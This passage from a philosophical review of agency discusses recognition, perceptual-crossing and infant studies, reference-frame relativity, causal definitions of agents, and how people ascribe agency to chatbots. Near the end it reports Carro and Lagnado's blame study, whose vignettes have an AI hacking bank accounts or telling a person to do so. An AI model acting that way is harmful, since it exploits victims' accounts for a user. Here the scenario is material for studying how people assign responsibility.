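Only Pippin's definition and Dennett's account of persons include reciprocity. Cummins would object to the entry for Barandiaran and colleagues, since he thinks their conditions presuppose an observer who frames the case. But deciding where a system ends does not yet amount to treating it as an agent. The observer in Orseau and colleagues' account only compares predictions, so she does not recognise anything in the full sense either. Luhmann comes closer with double contingency, in which two parties each treat the other as free to choose. But his observer can also attribute a refused loan to a bank clerk who has never heard of her, so the attribution need not be mutual.

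A defender of the claim could say that definitions without reciprocity describe something less than agency, and she is free to reserve the word "agent" for beings that hold each other to account. But this would not settle whether a bacterium acts, because people who disagree about that already agree that it cannot give reasons.

### Finding another person by touch

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that a person's sense of another's presence depends on being sensed in return. In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) studied pairs of people who could not see or hear each other. Each person moved a cursor along an invisible line and felt the same touch whenever it met any of three objects: a fixed object, the other person's cursor, or a lure that copied the other person's movements at a constant distance. Both people felt a touch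 when their cursors met, but when one person's cursor met the other's lure, only she felt it. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses*, a later paper on the method, compares two cursors meeting to two people looking into each other's eyes, and touching the lure to looking at someone who is looking away.

The participants had to click when they thought they had met their partner, and most clicks were correct. But each contact with the partner was no more likely to lead to a click than each contact with the lure. Most clicks were correct because contacts with the partner were more frequent. When two people searching for each other meet, both turn back, so they keep meeting. A person who turns back towards the lure soon loses it, because her partner has felt nothing and moves on.

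The pair therefore solved the problem even though neither person could tell their partner from the lure. Some took this as evidence that recognition happens partly in the interaction itself. Critics replied that a device clicking at random times would have been right about as often, so the interaction might have brought people together without helping either of them recognize the other. Charles Lenay and John Stewart then gave each object its own sound, and participants could identify their partner's sound. But they could have done so by noticing which moving object they met most often.

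Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, changed the task instead. They told 17 pairs to work as teams and help each other, in 15 trials of one minute. Each player could click once per trial, and a team won a point for a correct click and lost one for a mistake. Nobody learned the results until the end. This time the participants' clicks did distinguish the partner from the lure:

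| Object touched | Contacts | Clicks | Clicks per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17 |
| Lure | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65 |
| Fixed object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20 |

Both players clicked correctly in 131 trials, and only one did in 76. Players were right two-thirds of the time on average. If each player's success had been independent of the other's, both would have been right in about 112 trials and only one in about 114. Successes therefore tended to occur together, though this could be partly because some pairs were better than others. In the ten seconds before a click, successful pairs also alternated more between moving and being touched than players whose partners failed to find them.

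After each trial, players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (clearly). Players who clicked correctly gave an average rating of 3.11 when their partner also did and 2.75 when their partner did not. Players who clicked on the wrong object averaged 2.89, so those who found their partner without being found did not report a clearer experience than those who made a mistake.

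Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, repeated the experiment with 10 pairs and up to 20 trials. Players reported a clear experience for 44 per cent of clicks when both had found each other, 20 per cent of correct clicks that the partner had not matched, and 16 per cent of incorrect clicks. Joint success raised the ratings in the statistical model, but there was no evidence that individual success did. A separate study of adolescents by Hermans and co-workers, with only six trials per pair, also found that the experience was strongest when both players were right.

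These results are good evidence that people feel another's presence most clearly when the contact is mutual, but they do not show that being an agent depends on mutual contact. In the trials where only one player clicked correctly, a person at the other end was still moving a cursor and looking for her partner. The experimenters could score the clicks only because they knew who was controlling each cursor, whether or not the other player recognised her. The lure also copied a real person's deliberate movements and lacked only the ability to respond when touched, so players were detecting responsiveness to themselves.

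### An object that answers infants

Responsiveness also affects how infants treat unfamiliar things. Twelve-month-olds tend to look where an adult has turned to look, and psychologists disagree about whether this is because they credit the adult with a mind. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested whether 83 infants of this age would do the same with something that was not a person. Most of the infants faced a shapeless object about the size of a dog, covered in brown fake fur. The object had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants and no face for others.

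For one minute, the object either beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed a light when the infant moved, or beeped and flashed just as much but at times unrelated to what the infant did. It then turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps. Another group faced an adult stranger who responded to them. Johnson and colleagues counted how often each infant looked in the direction of the turn and subtracted the number of looks in the opposite direction.

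| What the infant faced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 1.18 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | −0.46 |

The last score does not differ reliably from zero, so infants ignored the turn only when the object neither had a face nor responded. All versions of the object had the same general shape and turned in the same way, so infants were not simply following any turning movement. In an earlier study by Johnson, adults who watched the object said things like "it was looking around the room" in the same conditions where infants followed its turns.

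The experiment counts against requiring reciprocity, even for one-way recognition. A face was enough even when the object did not respond to the infant at all. According to Beier and Carey (2013), the face and the responses can each be sufficient evidence for infants that a new thing has a direction of attention. That evidence can mislead. The object had no attention to direct and responded to the infants without recognising them, because experimenters behind a curtain were turning it with a hidden handle, and its light and beeper worked by remote control.

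Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not show what infants think when they follow an object's turn. The infants may think the object has a mind, or they may have learned that it is worth looking where responsive things turn.

### Who recognises first?

If a being becomes an agent only when another agent recognises it, it seems the first agent could never arise. Hegelians can answer that nobody has to be first. Two people who marry become spouses at the same moment, and each is a spouse only because the other is. In the same way, two beings could become agents together by recognising each other.

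This removes the problem about time but leaves one about definition. Suppose the rule is that something is an agent if and only if another agent treats it as one. Suppose also that Anna and Ben are alone and treat each other as agents. The rule is satisfied if both are agents, but it is also satisfied if neither is, because then no agent treats either of them as one. So we cannot use the rule to determine whether there are any agents.

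One can repair the rule by describing, without using the word "agent", how two beings must treat each other to count as agents. Pippin and Brandom could describe this treatment as asking for reasons and giving them. But a being must already be able to act in order to ask for a reason, just as a bride and groom must each be able to say "I do" before they are married. Mutual treatment can therefore create a new status only among beings that can already act in some simpler sense.

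Some accounts of self-understanding might seem to support the Hegelians. Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, argues that we understand others before we understand ourselves. Dix rejects the usual view that we work out what others think by imagining ourselves in their place, because our own thinking is hard to observe, as experts find when they try to explain how they do something, and because it is hard to see how evolution could have produced self-knowledge first, in small useful steps. Understanding others includes understanding what they think of us, and Dix suggests that this is how we become aware of ourselves. Research on children indicates at least that the two abilities develop together. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whom Webster quotes, similarly thought that people could not begin to struggle for recognition without some common ground from "the world of childhood".

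If Dix is right, self-knowledge has a social origin. But Dix distinguishes thinking and wanting from knowing that one thinks or wants. A cat can want to go out without thinking that it wants to. The first creatures to recognise each other could therefore have had wants, and acted on them, before that recognition.

### The castaway and the slave

A castaway alone on an island builds a shelter and catches fish. Nobody recognises him, but he is plainly acting. Higgins, drawing on Heidegger, replies that recognition does not require anyone else to be present. The things we use refer to other people, because we understand that others could use them too, and we act in roles that a society has shaped. When the castaway carves a fish-hook, he makes something anybody could fish with, probably in a way somebody taught him.

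This shows how much the castaway owes to others, but he now recognizes them without being recognized in return. If everyone who had ever known him died while he was fishing, he would still be an agent. A Hegelian could say that people need recognition to become agents but not to remain agents, much as a child needs others to learn to speak but can later talk to herself. That may well be true of human beings, but it would make recognition a cause of agency rather than part of what agency is.

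The case of a slave is more serious, because other people are present and deny him standing. If agency required their recognition, they could make him a non-agent by refusing it, and his complaint that they were treating an agent as a thing would be false. Hegelians do not want this result. They could reply that other slaves recognise him, but then his agency would depend on other slaves being present. They could instead say that his owner ought to recognise him, but then something about him must already call for recognition, such as his ability to plan and give reasons.

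The owner's behaviour also suggests that he knows this. He gives orders, threatens punishment and watches for attempts to escape, none of which he would do with a plough. Dennett quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that one can be extremely hostile to someone and still treat him as a person. The owner recognises the slave in this limited sense and relies on his agency, but denies him the right to own property, make contracts or answer back. This takes away much of what the slave could otherwise do, and Hegel was right that a person cannot fully realise his freedom without others who respect it. But the slave is still acting when he plans an escape and waits for a moonless night, and his plan depends on nobody recognising what he is doing.

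## Does dependence on an observer's choices leave a fact about agency?

A slave who plans an escape is acting whether or not his owner recognises him as an agent. But anyone who says this has already chosen to treat the man as one system and escape as his goal. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices, which they call arbitrary. If both claims are true, it is hard to see what fact such a judgement could describe.

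### Four choices

Abel and colleagues defend each of the four choices that make up a reference frame. For the system's boundary, they cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We may count the stick as part of the person or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it.

The observer also has to decide where an action comes from. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, one could describe falling as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. To trace an action to its source, the observer needs a causal model and has to choose its variables.

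Next, she has to decide what counts as having a goal. If a broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees, she can say that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues add a result from work on inferring goals from behaviour, which Stuart Russell discussed in 1998 and again with Andrew Ng in 2000. If every outcome is worth zero to a system, no action is better than any other, so whatever it does is the best it could do. Complete indifference is therefore a goal that fits all behaviour. To exclude it, the observer needs a further principle, such as preferring goals that help her predict behaviour.

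Finally, the observer has to decide what counts as adapting. Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, so we should ask what it is adaptive to.

Abel and colleagues leave the proof to later work and do not formally define a reference frame, though they suspect that their field already has the materials for both. They also suggest that observers might choose frames by how well those frames predict or explain, which fits badly with calling the choice arbitrary. "Arbitrary" can mean that nothing forces us to choose one frame, or that no frame is better than another, and their examples support only the first, weaker meaning.

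The four choices also differ in kind. Two observers can give different answers without disagreeing if one asks about the person and the other about the person with her stick. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case for this reason. Adapting is similar, because observers who disagree about whether a thermostat adapts can still agree on how it responds to temperature. Goals are a harder case, because two observers may credit one system with incompatible goals that fit its behaviour equally well.

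### What velocity has that agency may lack

If the passenger on the train walks forward at 1.5 metres per second and the train travels at 30, she is moving at 31.5 metres per second relative to the track. Anyone who knows the train's speed can work out her speed in one frame from her speed in the other. Some things are the same in both frames. If another passenger is sitting further up the carriage, the gap between them shrinks by 1.5 metres every second.

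*Wigner's Frame* (2025) makes a related point about quantum physics. If quantum states are relative to reference frames, then presumably all observers in the same frame have access to the same facts, so the states are relative without being subjective.

Abel and colleagues borrow the term "reference frame" from physics, but they give no rule for converting verdicts about agency from one frame to another. If such a rule exists, or if something about agency stays the same in every frame, then there can be a fact about agency even though it depends on a frame.

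*Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) found that agency can vary between observers' perspectives in a version of quantum theory where events need not have a definite order. Bob is a single observer from his own perspective, but from Alice's he may appear as two linked components, neither of them an independent agent. The theory still has a rule for moving between the two perspectives. But almost any consistent grouping of inputs and outputs can define an observer in this theory, so it is little help in explaining how a bacterium differs from a stone.

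### Moving the boundary

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examines what changes when we redraw the boundary between a learning program and its environment. Suppose a program learns to play a video game from pictures of the screen, and other code first shrinks each picture. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or part of its environment.

In a simple game of this kind, two screens appear equally often and there is only one button. Pressing it earns a point on screen A and nothing on screen B, but the two screens look identical once shrunk. If we count the shrinking as part of the program, the environment contains two situations, and pressing is worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If we count it as part of the environment, there is one situation, and pressing is worth 0.5 on average. The correct value of pressing therefore depends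 on where we draw the boundary, but the program predicts 0.5 and earns half a point per turn in either case.

Abel and colleagues cite Jiang for the claim that the best strategy depends on the boundary. The theorem they name is about whether data can confirm a common assumption in the theory of learning, but Jiang does make the claim elsewhere in the paper. If a second button earned a point on screen B, a player who could tell the screens apart would do best to switch buttons, but a player who saw only the shrunken pictures could not follow that strategy. Jiang also points out that the average score of any fixed way of playing is the same wherever we draw the line. Moving the boundary changes the standard we compare the program with, but not what the program does or earns. Observers with different boundaries therefore have the same events to explain. This does not make agency invariant, since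 a stone also follows the same path wherever we draw the line.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

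Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only three times out of four. If it heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, the probability is 0.3.

Suppose experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese will start heading left. It will also do so if the cheese stays where it was but the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four.

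Two further experiments can show why the mouse adapts. If the mouse gets cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. If the experimenters place the mouse on a random side whatever it chooses, it should stop responding to where the cheese is, which would show that it had been adapting because of the effects its choice would have.

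Once observers have agreed on the variables and on how to change them, the results do not depend on whether anyone thinks mice are agents. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies every decision, every goal and the agent to which each belongs. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, which include that agents always choose what is best for their goals and that only decisions respond to changes in the way the mouse's choice does. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds the agents in systems where only agents adapt this way, but it can't show that agency consists in adapting this way.

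By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. By the same reasoning, a bacterium that swims by a fixed rule might not be an agent alone, but might be one together with the evolution that shaped the rule. These verdicts are compatible because they are about different systems.

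*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) groups this definition with others that describe agents from outside, and warns that what counts as an agent under such definitions may vary with the level of agency an observer has in mind. That is true, but expecting more of an agent does not change how the mouse or the thermostat behaves in the experiments.

### Changing the variables

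To show how their results depend on the choice of variables, Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer blueprint, the thermometer someone builds from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

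If a modeller included only the thermometer, the procedure would find no decision, because the model would contain nothing for the thermometer to affect. This supports Abel and colleagues' claim that one choice of variables can reveal an agent where another does not.

But the verdicts change in a regular way. If a model leaves out the real goal, the procedure labels the causes of that goal as goals instead. If it leaves out the real decision, the procedure labels the effects of that decision as decisions. Someone with the full model can therefore work out the verdicts from smaller models, but nobody could deduce the blueprint from a model that contains only the thermometer and its correctness. That makes this rule weaker than the one for converting velocities between reference frames, which works in both directions. Still, leaving the blueprint out of a model doesn't show that nobody designed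 the thermometer.

Kenton and colleagues also limit which variables a modeller may choose. She must know how to measure and change each one. A variable's values must cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable may logically rule out a value of another. Many choices remain, but some models are plainly worse than others.

### When several agents make one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a rule for moving between a detailed model and a coarser one. You can change something in the detailed model and translate the outcome into the coarser terms, or you can translate the change first and see what happens in the coarser model. If both routes always lead to the same result, the coarser model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. A group of agents counts as a single agent if a valid abstraction represents it as one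 agent that responds rationally to a goal.

They apply this to a type of learning program with two parts, the actor and the critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims only to predict accurately. The actor aims only to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither aims at the reward, yet the whole program seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could model the program as a single agent but had not explained why.

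Suppose action A earns a reward 20% of the time and action B 70% of the time. The critic predicts 0.2 and 0.7, and the actor chooses B, as a single agent seeking reward would. If A starts to earn a reward 90% of the time, the critic revises its prediction, and both the actor and the single agent switch to A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models always agree in a one-step version of the program.

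Two agents who share a goal do not necessarily act as one. In a simple game, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive one point if both choose 0, two if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent who controlled both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But two players can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone, and the single-agent model would then predict the wrong outcome. It would predict correctly if each player expected the other to adjust to her choice, so whether the pair can be modeled as one agent also depends on how the players reason.

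Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted no change in pollution.

| How a country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
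|---|---|---|
| Payments that reward honest voting | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The payment scheme was bound to do well, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a formula of the same type as a single agent's. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. When a randomly chosen citizen makes each decision, the country has no stable preferences of its own, because the person whose preferences it follows keeps changing.

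These results clarify Cummins's question about the cat and her kittens. An observer may treat the family as one system, but it is one agent only if a single goal predicts how the family responds when circumstances change.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that regrouping can't always create an agent. If the parts of a system follow fixed rules whatever changes elsewhere, and the coarser description preserves all the differences in what the parts respond to, the whole can't be more than trivially an agent. An observer therefore can't turn a heap of stones into an agent by treating it as a single system. Of the results discussed here, this one comes closest to something that stays the same between frames.

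### If everything can be an agent

If we can describe every system as an agent, calling something an agent seems to tell us nothing about it. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that anything can count as an agent with the goal of complete indifference, but reply that this description leads to no false predictions and no informative ones either. To count as more than a trivial agent, a system must change its rule of behaviour in response to at least some changes elsewhere.

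MacDermott and colleagues have another answer. Complete indifference scores zero on their measure because it predicts no better than chance. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move towards it. They accept that this theorem may cover the stone, but object that zero is then the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. That equality is harmless, because a score of zero means the behaviour isn't directed at the cheese.

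The broken thermostat is a better counterexample. If it could have set the room to any of several temperatures, the goal of 20 degrees predicts its output perfectly and earns the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues notice a similar problem, that any deterministic system gets the top score for some goal about its own outputs. They recommend measuring goals about the surroundings instead, but this doesn't help if the room reaches 20 degrees.

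Another reply is to prefer simple goals. Simplicity alone can't exclude indifference, since no goal is simpler, so we have to consider prediction too. The broken thermostat then resembles Dennett's lectern, because "It always sets 20 degrees" is as short as any description of what it wants, and the goal adds nothing. Kenton and colleagues object that this approach fails for very simple agents. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the plain description is already so short that no goal could shorten it.

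They would intervene instead. Suppose someone alters the heating so that a setting of 20 makes the room 30 degrees. The broken thermostat will still set 20, so it is not an agent by their definition. But a working thermostat isn't one either, as the cooler showed. To tell the two apart, we have to make a different change, such as opening a window.

| System | Does its output change when the room cools? | Does its rule change when its output has a different effect? |
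|---|---|---|
| Broken thermostat | No | No |
| Working thermostat | Yes | No |
| Working thermostat together with its designers | Yes | Yes |

Everyone who does these experiments will get the same answers. So a speaker who calls a system an agent is saying something about that system, once she has explained which kind of response she means. Abel and colleagues could reply that she has now made the choice they were talking about. But she has chosen what "agent" means, as did the two observers who disagreed over whether an agent may change its goal, and the answers in the table do not depend on that choice.

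### What would settle the question

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any measure of goals is objective, and they support this view with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the networks' internal weights which task each had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But someone who ran the networks on examples from both tasks could presumably have told which task each had learned, so the goals were present but hard to read from the weights.

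Rajcic and Søgaard's general argument, that a measurement shows only how well a system fits a model, would also apply to temperature, since every reading depends on an instrument and a scale. We still regard temperature as objective, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings convert into each other and different instruments agree. Rajcic and Søgaard need to show that measurements of goals can't be reconciled this way. They raise one case that might be difficult, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. An experimenter could test for this by offering it a yellow sponge, but only if she had thought of that possibility.

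To show that agency itself depends on the observer in the same troubling way, Abel and colleagues would need two frames that cover the same system, use "agent" in the same sense and predict the same result for every possible experiment, but differ on whether the system is an agent. None of their examples meets all these conditions. McGregor and colleagues come closest, with a system to which a theorist can attribute either of two sets of beliefs and goals, and no behaviour could decide between them. But the system is an agent on both attributions, so only its beliefs and goals are undecided.

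A general rule for converting verdicts about agency from one frame to another would count strongly against Abel and colleagues' position. Jørgensen and colleagues have a partial rule, but it applies only where a valid abstraction exists, and it depends on what we count as rational. Nobody can prove that a general rule exists, or that none does, until someone defines precisely what a frame is and which frames are admissible.

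## How people ascribe agency, and whether they can be wrong

Researchers can test whether a mouse is an agent by moving the cheese and seeing whether the mouse adapts. Most people see agents at a glance, without any such test, and sometimes in things that nobody seriously believes to be agents. Psychologists have studied what makes them do this. If agency is something that observers ascribe, we need to know whether these quick ascriptions can be false, and what would make them so.

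### Triangles that fight

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They photographed cardboard shapes, moving them slightly between shots. They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The other 33 described animate beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 women told a connected story.

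Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as persons. Because of that instruction, their answers show how far people agree once they are looking for agents, not how readily they see them. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half the group saw two men fighting over a woman, while one viewer saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards and told much more varied stories, including one in which the large triangle is a prisoner whom the disc has come to kill.

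The basic effect has held up. About 75 years later, researchers made 32 new films of moving shapes, and their 66 viewers also described social events without being told to, though some did this much more than others.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which movements lead to which interpretations, not whether their viewers were correct. It is hard to say what would have counted as a mistake, because someone can describe a film as a love story without believing that cardboard can love. The purposes behind the movements belonged to the people who moved the cardboard, much as the reasoning behind Block's conversation machine belongs to its programmers.

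When Heider and Simmel summarised the film for their readers, they used words such as "chases" and "fight" because a purely geometrical description would have been "too complicated and too difficult to understand". Dennett would expect this if the film contains a real pattern that can be described more briefly in terms of agents than in terms of positions. A viewer who says that the large triangle chases the disc is reporting that pattern. Adding that the triangle is a jealous lover goes beyond it, and the film can't show whether the viewer who says this or the one who saw an angry mother is right.

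### Infants and the shortest path

Babies a few days old already prefer to look at shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed, according to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*. By the end of their first year, they seem to expect something more specific. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds a film of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle. After the infants had seen this repeatedly, the barrier disappeared. In some of the films that followed, the small circle went straight to the large one, and in others it jumped as before, though nothing was in the way.

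Infants usually look longer at what is new, but these infants looked longer at the old jump. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had expected the circle to take the most sensible route to its goal. Another group of infants had seen the same jumps with the barrier behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. They looked equally long at both endings, as if they had formed no expectation.

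Gergely and colleagues first thought that the infants were taking Dennett's intentional stance. Two of them later proposed something simpler in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998). We can explain why a chicken crossed the road by saying "to get to the other side" or "it wanted to be on the other side", and only the second explanation mentions the chicken's mind. Csibra and Gergely think infants start with explanations of the first kind, which relate an action to its outcome and the obstacles in the way. They admit that their evidence can't rule out that the infants also attribute desires. But nine-month-olds reacted in the same way, even to films that lacked the usual signs that a thing is alive.

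In *Teleological Stance*, a student thesis, Wik (2021) combined 15 papers on infants' expectation of efficient movement, covering 1,020 infants. Infants who had first seen efficient movement looked longer at the inefficient ending, by 0.43 standard deviations on average, while the control groups showed no reliable difference. Wik found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) analysed 76 studies of 1,899 infants, which included both inefficient actions and physical surprises, such as a ball that hangs in mid-air. Infants looked about two seconds longer at the unexpected event, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, and the evidence of publication bias was mixed. More recently, *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing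 Another Agent's Utility* tested 24 infants with a character that took a needless detour. The results were about 324 times more likely if infants look longer at inefficient movement than if they don't.

Later studies have cast doubt on some related findings. An influential study had suggested that 11-month-olds expect a hand to keep reaching for the same object after that object swaps places with another. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), a replication by several laboratories, reported that infants instead expected the hand to follow its old path. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) re-examined a finding that infants copy an odd action only if the adult chose it freely. They got the opposite result by changing how eye-catching the surroundings were, and concluded that distraction explained the finding better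 than an understanding of the adult's reasons.

An infant who expects the jumping circle to go straight is wrong whenever it jumps, and she responds by looking longer. So an expectation based on a goal can fail before the observer has learned to speak or picked up her society's rules about who counts as an agent. But the infants' responses can't establish what it takes to have a goal. In experiments by Biro and co-workers that Wik describes, 12-month-olds credited a goal to a ball that another ball had knocked into motion. Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that such a ball is the source of its movement, and the infants' responses don't require them to change that view.

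### Perceived agency and perceived experience

Adults can say which capacities they think a being has. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. In each survey, the respondent compared 13 characters, including a fetus, a frog, a dog, a robot, God and the respondent, on one capacity, such as feeling pain. For each of the 78 possible pairs, the respondent judged which character had more of that capacity. Gray and colleagues then looked for groups among the 18 capacities that had similar patterns of scores across the characters.

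The mental capacities fell into two groups. The first, called Experience, includes hunger, fear, pain and joy, and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. The second, called Agency, includes self-control, planning, memory and thought, and accounted for 8 per cent. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. The more Agency a character had, the more people thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience). The more Experience it had, the more painful people said it would be for them to harm it (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency).

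Later studies have repeated this result with the same method, but studies using other methods have not always done so. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, found the same two groups when they asked people to compare characters. But they thought this method revealed how people sort beings, not how they sort abilities. In four further studies, with 1,442 people, they asked each person about 40 abilities of a single being, or of a beetle and a robot side by side. The abilities then fell into three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had every participant judge a wide range of beings and found only one dimension. In research on robots, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reported two groups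 again, but with morality under Experience. The first experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* produced three groups until the researchers set their software to find two.

Gray and colleagues' label "Agency" can be misleading, because it covers recognising emotions but not having desires, which they found under Experience. Weisman and colleagues found that working towards a goal was grouped with the mind, and having desires with the body. A bacterium might score close to zero on Gray and colleagues' Agency and still act for a goal in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense.

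These surveys therefore show only how people judge. For example, they show that people credit God with a great deal of planning and very little hunger, but not whether anyone is doing the planning. The link with punishment fits the view that agency is a licence to hold a being accountable, but it fits equally well with the view that people first decide who can plan and then hold those beings responsible.

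### Two names for one chatbot

In a 2024 experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff, some people who had talked to a chatbot described it in a questionnaire as something like an agent, and others did not. Timaite and Castelle, who report this result, take it as a sign that agency depends on who is ascribing it, since even people who share a language and a culture can differ. But people often disagree about matters of fact too, as when two doctors disagree about whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour.

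PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a smaller but more revealing experiment, in which 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants rated Sam as more capable of acting and feeling, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

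If agency depends on what a system is like or what it can do, Sam and D12 had the same amount of it. Anyone who rated Sam higher was therefore wrong about at least one of them, and we can tell this without knowing how much agency either had. Abel and colleagues can accept this, because the participants had received false information about one of the chatbots rather than choosing two different frames. Only someone who thinks that being an agent is just being taken for one has to say that the introduction made Sam more of an agent.

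It is harder to say what would correct a user who credits a chatbot with more agency than it has. Freire and colleagues discuss Cappelen and Dever's point that the impression of talking to an agent soon faded with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. They reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations and that, even where a model stays consistent, its success may only strengthen the illusion. By Dennett's standard, though, an ascription that keeps predicting well isn't an illusion, so someone who thinks it is one has to look for the error inside the system.

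### Who gets the blame?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people in Britain and the United States divide responsibility between a person and an AI. Participants read a version of a story in which one of the two gives an instruction and the other hacks bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame. About 50 to 90 people read each version. The table gives the average blame ratings.

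| Who instructs whom? | What is the instruction? | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person instructs AI | Make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Person instructs AI | Make money | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructs person | Make money by hacking | 57 | 87 |
| AI instructs person | Make money | 26 | 94 |

People put most of the blame on whoever chose to hack when the instruction left the method open. When the instruction specified hacking, they blamed the person more than the AI in either role. In another version, where the AI chose both the goal and the method, people rated its blame at 73, almost the same as when it chose only the method.

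These judgements depend on facts that people can get wrong. Suppose the bank's investigators first believe that the user asked only for money, and then find a message in which he ordered the hacking. They will shift their blame from the AI to him and say that their earlier judgement was mistaken. But who chose what doesn't fully explain the blame, because people blamed a human hacker more than an AI that had made the same choice. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. We can't tell from the ratings whether this is a prejudice or a reasonable belief about AI systems.

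Another of Carro and Lagnado's results looks more like an error. In one version, they divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's instruction was still just to make money, but the blame he received fell from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado think people spread responsibility over all the parties in a story, although nobody had told the participants that their ratings had to add up to a fixed total. The way an observer divides up one party can therefore change her judgment of another who has done nothing different.

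### Why evolution might favour false alarms

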